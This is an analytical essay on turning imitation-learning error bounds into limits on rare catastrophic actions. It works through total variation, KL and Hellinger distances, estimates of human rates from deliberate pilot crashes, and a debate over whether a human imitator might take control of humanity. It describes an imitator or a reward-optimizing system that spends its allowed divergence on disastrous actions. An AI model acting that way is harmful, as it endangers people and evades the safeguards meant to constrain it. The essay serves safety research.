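# From imitation-error bounds to the probability of rare catastrophic actions

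## Imitators, trajectories and distances between distributions

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns how to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs, and training a language model on human text is closely related. The *demonstrator* is the person, or more generally the policy, whose behaviour was recorded. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The *imitator* is the learned system, which is meant to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator.

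Under some assumptions, mathematicians can prove that an imitator ends up within a small distance, usually written epsilon, of its demonstrator. That is reassuring about everyday performance. What it implies about a disaster that the demonstrator would cause only once in a billion attempts is much less obvious, and depends strongly on which distance the proof uses.

### How behaviour cloning trains an imitator

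People use imitation mostly because showing a task is easier than specifying it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, points out that demonstrating a task can be easier or safer than programming it or letting the robot experiment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. A log stores what the demonstrator observed at each moment and which action followed. Given an observation, the learning system outputs a probability for every available action, and training adjusts it so that the recorded actions get as much probability as possible. The usual score is the log loss, where lower is better. It is the sum, over all recorded actions in the dataset, of the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the system gave that action.

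Suppose a driver stops at nine amber lights in ten and drives through the rest. A model that gives stopping a probability of 0.8 has a loss of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 when the driver stops and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 when the driver goes, for an average of 0.362. A model that gives stopping a probability of 0.9 averages 0.325, and no model can average less because the driver's choices are partly random. So training pushes the model from 0.8 towards 0.9. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language modelling uses the same scheme, with the next fragment of text as the action.

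Proofs about behaviour cloning usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner can represent. A learner that could only choose between 0.5 and 0.8 at the amber light would violate this assumption, and no quantity of recordings would get it to 0.9. This is a small worry for a two-way choice but a large one for a whole human being. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) need realizability for their theorems in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, but they concede that a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real one.

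### From a policy to a distribution over trajectories

Log loss on recordings measures the imitator's error only in situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the imitator is acting, its own small errors change what it sees next. *Physical AI* gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to observations unlike any in the training data, so low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs. The comparison must therefore cover the whole course of events under each of the two policies.

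A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in it. The environment produces an observation, with some probability that depends on what has happened so far. The policy picks an action, also with some probability, and the environment responds. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the probability of the trajectory τ:

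$$\Pr(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} E(o_t\mid h_t)\;\pi(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step t, $h_t$ is the history before that step, E is the environment and π is the policy. If the light at a junction is amber with probability 0.3 when the driver arrives, and the driver then stops with probability 0.9, the one-step trajectory "amber, stop" has probability 0.27. The probabilities of all trajectories sum to one, so a policy and an environment together determine a distribution over trajectories.

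If the imitator replaces the driver, only the π factors change, provided that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever took it. Cohen and colleagues call such a setting fair. They also let the environment and the demonstrator depend on the entire history, as in the formula above, whereas Foster and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. This difference does not affect the definitions here.

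A *catastrophic event* is a specified set of trajectories that count as disasters. For the driver, it might be every trip in which the car kills someone. Because the event is a set, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its trajectories, and nobody has to decide which action was the fatal one. We need to compare two probabilities of this event per episode: the *human rate*, q, when the demonstrator acts, and the *imitator rate*, p, when the imitator acts. Safety claims are about p, but an imitation guarantee gives a distance between two whole distributions.

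### Total variation, KL, Hellinger and Rényi

D(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ when the demonstrator acts, and I(τ) is its probability when the imitator acts. The formulas below also apply to the choice at the amber light, which has only two outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator stops with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, while a half-trained imitator stops with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2.

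**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event A:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,I)=\max_A\,|D(A)-I(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_\tau|D(\tau)-I(\tau)|$$

Total variation (TV) ranges from 0 to 1, and at the amber light it is 0.1. The best possible judge, shown a single outcome that is equally likely to come from either source, can identify the source with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 55% here. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) omits the factor of one half from the definition, so its total variation for the same example is 0.2.

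**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL, is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It has a direction, because the average can run over what the demonstrator does or over what the imitator does. *Forward KL* averages over the demonstrator's behaviour:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|I)=\sum_\tau D(\tau)\ln\frac{D(\tau)}{I(\tau)}$$

For the amber light it is 0.037 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). That is the gap between the two average losses computed earlier, 0.362 and 0.325. Average log loss always exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly the forward KL, which is why ordinary training reduces this quantity. *Reverse KL* averages over the imitator's behaviour:

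$$\mathrm{KL}(I\|D)=\sum_\tau I(\tau)\ln\frac{I(\tau)}{D(\tau)}$$

Here it comes to 0.044. The direction hardly matters at an amber light. It matters a great deal for actions the demonstrator almost never takes, because these get almost no weight in the forward average, however often the imitator takes them. Forward KL is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes, and reverse KL is infinite if the imitator sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never would.

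**Squared Hellinger distance** compares square roots of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(D,I)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{D(\tau)}-\sqrt{I(\tau)}\right)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and 2. At the amber light it is 0.020. It is useful here because proofs about behaviour cloning tend to bound it. Given realizability, Foster and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions by a quantity inversely proportional to the number of recorded trajectories, even when the demonstrator acts partly at random.

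**Rényi divergence** is a family of distances with an adjustable order, alpha, and larger orders give more weight to large ratios between the probabilities. For the imitator relative to the demonstrator the formula is

$$R_\alpha(I\|D)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_\tau I(\tau)^{\alpha}\,D(\tau)^{1-\alpha}$$

In the amber-light example, the divergence of order 2 is 0.105. At orders 0, 1 and infinity, the divergence is defined as a limit of the formula. Van Erven and Harremoës explain that order 1 gives the KL divergence (reverse KL here, because the imitator's distribution comes first) and that infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest ratio I(τ)/D(τ) over all trajectories. The imitator drives through amber twice as often as the demonstrator, so the infinite-order value is ln 2, or 0.693. The divergence never falls as the order rises. An upper bound on the infinite-order value is a *likelihood-ratio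 bound*, which guarantees that the imitator makes no trajectory more than a fixed factor likelier than the demonstrator does.

### One catastrophe in a billion episodes

Suppose a human demonstrator causes a catastrophe in one of every billion episodes, so the human rate is q = 10⁻⁹. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the deployed system runs a billion episodes a year. Suppose also that we have proved that the total variation distance between an imitator's trajectories and the demonstrator's is 0.01 per episode. These figures are illustrative.

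An error of 0.01 is small for many purposes. The best possible judge, shown one episode, would name its source correctly 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But a total variation of 0.01 allows the probability of any event to differ by up to 0.01, so the guarantee permits an imitator catastrophe rate of 0.010000001, about ten million times the human rate. Over the year's billion episodes, the expected number of catastrophes would be one with the demonstrator and could be about ten million with this imitator.

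An imitator reaches the limit if it behaves exactly as the demonstrator does in 99 episodes out of 100 and causes a catastrophe in the other, with the same kinds of catastrophe in the same proportions as the demonstrator's own rare ones. This changes how often catastrophes happen but not the relative probabilities of trajectories among catastrophic episodes or among safe ones. Each sum over trajectories therefore reduces to a sum over two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, as in the amber-light example.

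| Distance | Amber light | Imitator with a 1% catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL | 0.044 | 0.151 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.105 | 11.5 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.693 | 16.1 |

By the first three measures, the disastrous imitator is *closer* to its demonstrator than the harmless one at the amber light. Forward KL, the quantity that training minimizes, is only 0.010 because the catastrophe enters the average with a weight of one in a billion. Nearly all of the 0.010 comes from the imitator making ordinary episodes 1% less likely than the demonstrator does. In reverse KL the catastrophe has a weight of 0.01, and the result is fifteen times larger. The infinite-order value, 16.1, is the logarithm of ten million, the factor by which the imitator makes the catastrophe more likely.

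Cohen and colleagues argue that we should worry much less when an event's probability rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, because people arrange their affairs so that truly devastating events stay very rare. Both changes are about 0.01 in total variation. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning, which assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be, do not distinguish between them.

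### Why proposals to imitate people need the missing step

Several proposals for building safe AI rely on making the system resemble a human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that imitation learning has many of the same safety benefits as its own approach, because the system would only be trying to produce what safe humans produce. It also expects pure imitation to stop at the capability of the people imitated. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims to build "predictably boundable systems", though a bound on behaviour does little for safety unless it covers the behaviour we fear. A later forum post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, bases an alignment plan on imitating one particular human.

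In the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what appears on the screen and what they type, learning their joint policy, and then running a great many copies faster than people think. The discussion below the post considers as many as seven billion copies. Cohen also describes a version that hands the decision back to the people whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount from seeing their choice. When it acts alone, the forward KL from the people's policy to its own prediction is below that threshold divided by the probability it assigns to the true policy. This guarantee is in forward KL and applies per decision, so getting a yearly number of catastrophes from it requires converting KL to the probability of an event, then extending the result over a whole episode, and then over all the copies.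 The discussion covers whether the remaining errors would be of a dangerous kind, but gives no estimate of their rate.

The fullest recent defence of the idea omits the same quantity. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction, partly because no human has ever taken control of humanity and an imitator that did so would be easy to tell from a person. They assume that an advanced imitator will imitate well, but they give no error rate. By the standard of a judge who sees one episode, an imitator with a total variation of 0.01 also imitates well. The 1% imitator above is contrived, and much of the paper argues against proposed reasons why a trained system would err in so malign a way. That argument may well be right, but it concerns where errors fall, which a bound on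 their size does not establish.

The question also applies to systems that do more than imitate. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), developers of the leading language models of the time tuned them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and used a KL penalty to keep them close to a purely predictive "base policy". A developer who relies on that penalty to prevent disasters needs to know how probable a disaster can be when the KL is small.

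## Define the catastrophic event and estimate the human rate

The running example assumes a human rate, q, of one catastrophe in a billion episodes. Estimating q for real demonstrators first requires defining the event, the unit over which its rate is measured, the population, and the situations. These choices can change q by a factor of a million even if people's behavior stays the same.

### Which event, and per what

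A catastrophic event is a set of trajectories, so an observer must be able to tell from the record whether an episode belongs to it. "The car kills someone" meets this requirement, but "the driver was reckless" doesn't until someone lists what counts as reckless. The event must also happen before the episode ends. If a worker sabotages a valve and it bursts a month after the episode ends, the record won't show the burst. Counting the sabotage as the event fixes this and makes the event more common, so its rate is easier to estimate, but someone must then separately estimate how often sabotage leads to a burst.

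The unit of exposure matters even more. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example works through 2,000 episodes a year for 40 years.

| Unit of exposure | Human rate |
|---|---|
| One step | 10⁻¹² |
| One episode of 1,000 steps | 10⁻⁹ |
| One working year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One career | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One year of the deployed system (a billion episodes) | 1 expected catastrophe |

All five rows describe the same behaviour. A comparison between an imitator and a person is only meaningful within one row.

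Aviation doctors make such conversions routinely. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, explains one in its 2016 report on the Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot flew an airliner with 150 people on board into a mountain. In its medical manual, the International Civil Aviation Organization accepts a risk of 10⁻⁷ per flying hour. It allots a tenth of that to the failure of any single system, such as the pilot, and a tenth of the pilot's share to sudden illness, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour. But illness is dangerous mainly in critical phases, which make up at most a tenth of a flight, so the limit on illness can be ten times higher. A second pilot fails to take over at most once in a hundred times, which raises the limit another hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶ per hour. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a pilot may have up to a 1% yearly risk of sudden incapacity.

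So one in a billion per hour and one in a hundred per year are the same standard here. A factor of ten thousand comes from switching from hours to years. The other factor of a thousand comes from assumptions about the situation, mostly that a healthy colleague is sitting in the next seat.

### What a clean record can show

Often the record contains no catastrophe at all. If episodes are independent and each has probability q of catastrophe, then n episodes all pass safely with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

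$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. With ten patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

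For a million clean episodes the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3,000 times the rate in the running example. A demonstrator would produce a clean million 99.9% of the time if q = 10⁻⁹, 90% of the time if q = 10⁻⁷, and 37% of the time if q = 10⁻⁶, so a clean record hardly distinguishes 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁷. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion clean episodes, or 1.5 million working years at 2,000 episodes a year. Even a demonstrator whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ would have at least one catastrophe in that many episodes 95% of the time. A later section applies the same arithmetic to testing an imitator by failure-free runs.

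Independence is a strong assumption when the episodes come from a few people. If 2% of the population would cause a catastrophe in 1% of their episodes and everyone else were perfectly safe, the average rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose we recorded 10,000 episodes from each of 100 people. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them would be dangerous, in which case all million episodes would be clean. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly seventy times lower than the true average. When the risk is concentrated in particular people, the number of people recorded matters more than the number of episodes.

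A Bayesian would combine the clean record with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believed about q beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for informative priors, partly because the standard "noninformative" ones disagree with each other. After a million clean episodes, a uniform prior gives an average estimate for q of 10⁻⁶, and the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives half that. With a prior that averages 10⁻⁹ and carries the weight of a billion earlier episodes, the estimate stays at almost exactly 10⁻⁹. That estimate can be sensible, but the million episodes barely affect it. Anyone who reports it should be able to say where the prior came from, and for rare human disasters it will usually have to come from the history of some comparable group of people.

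### Airline pilots who crash on purpose

Airline pilots are about the best comparison group available. Airlines and regulators select them and check their health, passengers trust them, and any of them could kill a hundred or more people on an ordinary working day, as a few have deliberately done.

Kenedi, Friedman and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, searched medical and aviation sources and found six crashes between 1982 and 2015 in which the evidence pointed to an airline pilot killing the people on board. The six crashes killed 572 people. Kenedi and colleagues marked three of them only as "probable". The BEA's search for precedents used a wider definition, which also included cases where investigators could not rule out intent or where a crew member's mental disorder affected safety. It found twelve events since 1980, not counting Germanwings. Nobody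 died in five of the twelve, and one concerned a flight attendant. Both lists are reasonable, but only the narrower one is limited to deliberate mass killing.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 998 million departures and 1,969 million flight-hours from 1959 to 2025. These totals exclude turboprops and aircraft built in China or the former Soviet Union, so the list must also exclude the Moroccan turboprop that crashed in 1994, which leaves five jets.

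Two later crashes are candidates. China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in 2022 with 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board released its report on the flight recorder in spring 2026. The recorder shows the fuel switches of both engines moving to cutoff at cruising height, according to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that aviation experts consider the dive a deliberate act from within the cockpit. Air India flight 171 crashed in 2025, killing 260 people. Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reported in May that investigators increasingly suspected deliberate action by a pilot in that crash. The investigation had produced no final finding by 18 November, when India's solicitor general told a court that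 it was nearing completion, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026).

| Jet crashes counted as deliberate | Number | Per billion flights | Per billion flight-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenedi and colleagues, without "probable" cases | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Kenedi and colleagues, all | 5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus China Eastern | 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
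| The same, plus China Eastern and Air India | 7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

Jenkins and Butterworth (2023), in *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides*, reach a similar figure using a different method. They count six crashes, including the turboprop, in more than a billion flights over 40 years.

These counts are probably too low. Kenedi and colleagues think that investigators usually name suicide only when the evidence is incontrovertible, and they treat the known cases as a lower limit. Jenkins and Butterworth note that somebody almost always disputes such a finding, and that Egypt never accepted it for the EgyptAir crash of 1999. Sources disagree even on basic facts. Kenedi and colleagues say the Moroccan co-pilot was locked out of the cockpit, while the BEA says he was inside but unable to counter the captain. Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 amid press speculation about a pilot, is on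 neither list. Because there are only six events, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 per billion flights.

The human rate for this event is several per billion flights, and the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of two or three, even after nearly a billion flights and some of the most thorough accident investigations in any industry. At six per billion, and with the 38.7 million flights that Airways reports for 2025, we should expect about one such crash every four years. With two pilots on each flight, the rate per pilot is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Over a career of, say, 15,000 flights, that is roughly one pilot in 22,000.

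The rate also depends heavily on the situation. In four of the five jet crashes up to 2015, investigators found or suspected that the other pilot had left the cockpit. Suppose that a pilot is alone at the controls for ten minutes of an average two-hour flight. Then four crashes fall in about 164 million hours with one pilot at the controls, and one falls in the remaining 1.8 billion hours. The rates are 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour alone and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour with a colleague, a ratio of more than forty. An average over ordinary flights, nearly all of them spent beside a colleague, is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would do alone. Removing co-pilots wouldn't necessarily multiply the crashes by forty, though, because some of these men seem to have waited until they were alone. The manual's hundredfold allowance for a second pilot is reasonable for a heart attack, but not for a pilot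 who waits for the second pilot to leave.

### When nobody has ever had the power

Airline pilots have had the power to commit the act in question many millions of times. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator would not take control of humanity because no human ever has, but there is no comparable record of humans having the power to do so. Their catastrophe also requires the system, once in total control, to cause or allow human extinction, which they say very few humans in that position would accept. In the terms used here, they argue that q is practically zero.

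Roughly a hundred billion people have lived and none has taken control of humanity, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a hundred billion lives. This naive count seems to support a very low human rate. But a commenter on a forum link to Cohen and Hutter's essay objects that nobody has ever had the ability to take control, so we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly acquired it.

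The objection is that, if we want to know how often people take control when they can, n should count only the people who could, and there have been none. With n = 0, we would see no takeovers whatever the rate, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 100%. Someone might argue that a few historical rulers came close enough to count. If there were ten of them and none took control, the limit would be 26%.

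A defender of the essay replied that ability and desire are somewhat linked. Most people given ten million dollars would not run large risks to turn it into ten trillion, so a good imitator would not either, and would never get near the position in question. The defender added that people usually gain power slowly, and that many imitators would exist at once, making it hard for any one to dominate. The commenter answered that people gain power slowly because they cannot gain it quickly. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people, let alone fewer than 1%, would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

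Nobody has taken control, but we would see that under either account of human motives, so the commenter seems to me clearly right about what the historical record supports. The defender's point about money is better evidence, because people do choose how much wealth and risk to take on. But those choices involve ordinary ranges of wealth, and the dispute is about what happens far outside them.

The extinction half of the argument is stronger. The commenter is "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want extinction, but he calls this a weak statement compared with thousands of years of direct evidence. It also falls far short of showing a rate of one in a billion. The defender argues that endorsing extinction means endorsing one's own death and the deaths of family and friends. But the prospect of one's own death does not stop everyone. On the rough figures above, about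 one pilot's career in 22,000 ends with the pilot killing everyone on board or trying to. Killing a planeload of strangers is very different from killing everybody, so that figure can't stand in for the extinction rate, but it does show that "very few" can mean far more than one in a billion.

The human rate also depends on which people the system imitates. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed to extremists who call for mass death and asked what would happen if someone imitated them. The defender answered that the leading systems imitate most of humanity, and that calling for extinction is different from being willing to cause it. Both replies are reasonable, but an average over most of humanity still includes its worst members. If one person in a million would use a certain power catastrophically, and the system copies the whole population faithfully, it will misuse that power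 in about one case in a million, a thousand times the rate in the running example.

### The rate that the comparison needs

An imitation guarantee compares two policies in the same environment. So the human rate that belongs beside the imitator rate is the rate at which demonstrators would cause the catastrophe if they sat in the imitator's seat, with its permissions, its speed, its tools and whatever supervision it has. If w(s) is the probability that an episode presents situation s, and q(s) is the probability that a demonstrator in that situation causes the catastrophe, then, with each episode sorted into one situation,

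$$q=\sum_s w(s)\,q(s)$$

Recordings give an average weighted by the situations that the demonstrators met. Deployment changes the weights.

Suppose a technician gets an unwatched chance to switch off a plant's emergency shutdown in one episode in a million, and misuses one such chance in a thousand. If nothing else at the plant can cause the catastrophe, q is 10⁻⁹, as in the running example. An imitator then takes over the job, and because it has administrator access, it gets the same chance in one episode in a hundred. Even with zero imitation error, it causes the catastrophe at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per episode, as the technician would with the same access. Over a billion episodes a year, that is an average of 10,000 catastrophes instead of one.

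The original recordings would have given no warning, because a million of them would contain about one such chance, and the technician would almost certainly have let it pass. For powers that no person has held, such as running a thousand coordinated copies of oneself, the recordings contain no chances, and q(s) describes what people would do in circumstances they have never been in. A developer could try to stage some of these situations for people who believe they are real. If 1,000 people each faced the unwatched shutdown switch and none misused it, the rule of three would put q(s) below 0.3%. Since the imitator gets one chance in a hundred episodes, that bound allows a human rate as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵ per episode, 30,000 times the figure that the running example assumes.

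## Bounds that add a fixed error: total variation, forward KL and Hellinger distance

Given a human rate q for the job the imitator will actually do, an imitation guarantee can set a limit on the imitator rate p. Here q is 10⁻⁹ per episode, and the guarantee covers whole trajectories, so an error of 0.01 already includes all 1,000 steps. The derivations for total variation, forward KL and squared Hellinger distance differ, but all three give a limit of about 0.01, however small q is.

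### Total variation, and an imitator that reaches the limit

A catastrophe is an event, so if the total variation between demonstrator and imitator is at most ε, then

$$p\le q+\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01 the limit would still be 0.01 if the human rate were one in a trillion, or zero.

Nobody can squeeze a much smaller limit out of the same information, because some imitators come extremely close to this one. Suppose that some course of action is certain to cause the catastrophe, and let C be a policy that follows it. At the start of each episode the imitator draws a random number. With probability 0.99 it acts exactly as the demonstrator would for the whole episode, and with probability 0.01 it follows C. Its distribution over trajectories is a mixture:

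$$I(\tau)=0.99\,D(\tau)+0.01\,C(\tau)$$

For any event A, I(A) − D(A) equals 0.01 × (C(A) − D(A)). Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the total variation is at most 0.01. The imitator's rate, p = 0.99q + 0.01, is below the limit of q + 0.01 by 0.01q, or one in a hundred billion.

An optimizer can arrive at something like this without anyone designing it. In their work on reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a base policy, Cohen and colleagues also consider a system that maximizes a score while keeping its total variation from the base policy under a threshold. They prove that the system raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the score, even when the base policy copies a trusted person perfectly. If the score is flawed and the best-scoring actions are disastrous, the system uses the whole total variation allowance to make those actions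 more likely.

A large total variation distance isn't evidence of danger, because an imitator that refused every task could have a distance near 1 and never cause a catastrophe.

### Merging trajectories into two outcomes

Total variation is easy to convert into a bound on an event's probability because its definition already refers to events. KL and Hellinger distance are sums over trajectories, and a 1,000-step episode has astronomically many possible trajectories. The data-processing inequality gets around this. Transforming the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, *Fano's inequality for random variables*, 2017). In particular, "discarding part of an observation cannot increase the divergence" (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023).

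The amber light shows how this works. Suppose that the demonstrator brakes hard with probability 0.5, brakes gently with probability 0.4 and goes with probability 0.1, while the imitator's probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The forward KL over the three outcomes is 0.097 nats. Now merge the two kinds of braking into "stop". The probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 for the demonstrator and 0.8 and 0.2 for the imitator, and the forward KL falls to 0.037. The imitator brakes hard too rarely and gently too often, and merging hides both errors. For any group A of trajectories, the general fact behind this is

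$$\sum_{\tau\in A}D(\tau)\ln\frac{D(\tau)}{I(\tau)}\;\ge\;D(A)\ln\frac{D(A)}{I(A)}$$

with equality when the ratio D(τ)/I(τ) is the same throughout the group.

So if we sort all trajectories into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the distance between the two-outcome distributions is no larger than the distance between the original trajectory distributions. Any bound on the original distance therefore gives a bound that involves only the two catastrophe probabilities, q and p.

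### Forward KL

Let K be the guaranteed limit on forward KL. After merging,

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K$$

As q goes to 0 with p fixed, the first term vanishes and the second becomes ln(1/(1 − p)). Solving for p gives

$$p\le 1-e^{-K}$$

For K = 0.01 this is 0.00995. Solving the full inequality numerically with q = 10⁻⁹ raises the limit by less than 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the human never causes the catastrophe, a mixture of the kind above with weight 1 − e⁻ᴷ on C reaches the limit exactly.

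Pinsker's inequality, which many people would use here, gives a looser limit. It bounds total variation by the square root of K/2, which for K = 0.01 is 0.071, seven times the limit we just derived. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) compares it with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of 1 − e⁻ᴷ. Pinsker's is tighter up to about 1.594 nats. Above 2 nats it is vacuous because its limit exceeds 1, while the Bretagnolle–Huber limit always stays below 1. For K = 0.01, Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.0998, and the square of that is the limit for an event that the demonstrator never causes.

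Pinsker's inequality is loose here because it covers every event, including those with a probability near one half. A forward KL of 0.01 does let the probability of such an event move from 0.5 to 0.570. An event that starts near zero can't move as far, because each percentage point of imitator probability taken from the ordinary episodes costs about 0.01 nats. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of the two-outcome KL, and points out that one can always solve the two-outcome inequality numerically and get a tighter answer. For people who want a formula, a refined version of Pinsker's inequality gives

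$$p\le q+\sqrt{2qK}+2K$$

which is 0.020 in the running example. It is twice as high as necessary, but it is still far better than 0.071.

### Squared Hellinger distance

Write h² for the guaranteed limit on the squared Hellinger distance, and h for its square root. Merging gives

$$\left(\sqrt p-\sqrt q\right)^2+\left(\sqrt{1-p}-\sqrt{1-q}\right)^2\le h^2$$

The second square can't be negative, so we can drop it. Then √p is at most √q + h, and

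$$p\le\left(\sqrt q+h\right)^2=q+2h\sqrt q+h^2$$

*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an inequality of this form to upper-bound an event's probability under one distribution when its probability under a nearby distribution is small.

With h² = 0.01, the three terms are 10⁻⁹, 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.01. The limit is 0.010006, so the added error is essentially the squared distance, 0.01, and not the distance, 0.1. A general-purpose conversion loses this. Gerchinovitz and colleagues list one of Le Cam's inequalities, which in the notation here is

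$$p\le q+\sqrt{h^2\left(1-h^2/4\right)}$$

and comes to 0.0999. Like Pinsker's, it is valid for every event and about right for an event near one half. Someone who turns a Hellinger guarantee into total variation and then adds it to q ends up ten times too high.

The middle term matters only when h² is very small. If h² equals q, the limit is 4q, and the middle term contributes half of it.

A quoted Hellinger distance may need converting before it is used in these formulas, because definitions differ. If 0.01 is the unsquared distance, then h² is 0.0001 and the limit drops to about one in ten thousand. Sason defines the squared distance with an extra factor of one half, so a value of 0.01 under that definition means h² = 0.02 here.

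The strongest results on behaviour cloning use Hellinger distance. A similar guarantee in forward KL is harder to get because log loss has no upper limit, so a single action to which the imitator gives almost no probability can make it arbitrarily large. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. Foster and colleagues give roughly this reason for their choice, then use the distance to bound how far an imitator's expected reward falls below the demonstrator's.

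Their theorems also cover catastrophes. If the reward is 1 for an episode without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the shortfall in expected reward is p − q. For a demonstrator who never acts at random, their bound is p ≤ q + 4h², or 0.04 in the running example. For a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random, the bound has a term in h², with a logarithmic factor, and a second term √(6σ²h²), where σ² is no larger than the variance of the total reward. That variance is q(1 − q) here, so the second term is at most about 2.4h√q, close to the 2h√q above. Merging trajectories gives smaller constants and a shorter proof, but it applies only to quantities between 0 and 1.

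The limits in this section also cover disasters of different sizes, because they still hold if q and p stand for expected harm. Suppose an observer gives each trajectory a harm score between 0 and 1, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the score. Heads is an event, and its probability is the expected harm. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use an equivalent device to extend the data-processing inequality from events to any quantity between 0 and 1. If a score of 1 means eight billion deaths, a total variation of 0.01 allows the imitator's expected deaths per episode to exceed the demonstrator's by up to 80 million.

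### Why none of these distances excludes the mixture

The imitator that follows C in one episode out of a hundred has a small total variation, a small forward KL and a small Hellinger distance all at once. One inequality explains all three. Whatever C does, the imitator makes every trajectory at least 0.99 times as likely as the demonstrator does, because it copies the demonstrator 99% of the time. The ratio D(τ)/I(τ) is therefore never above 1/0.99, and

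$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|I)\le\ln\frac{1}{0.99}=0.01005,\qquad \mathrm{Hel}^2(D,I)\le 2-2\sqrt{0.99}=0.01003$$

Neither limit depends on C, so both are the same whether C is a policy of blowing up a chemical plant or a harmless one of humming while working. Combining the three guarantees would not help, since the same imitator satisfies all of them.

Reverse KL is sensitive to C. In the running example it is at least 0.15 nats, and it would be infinite if the human rate were exactly zero. This is why a limit on reverse KL can give a bound on the probability of C that shrinks with q. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a small forward KL is typically all we can expect from training a system to imitate.

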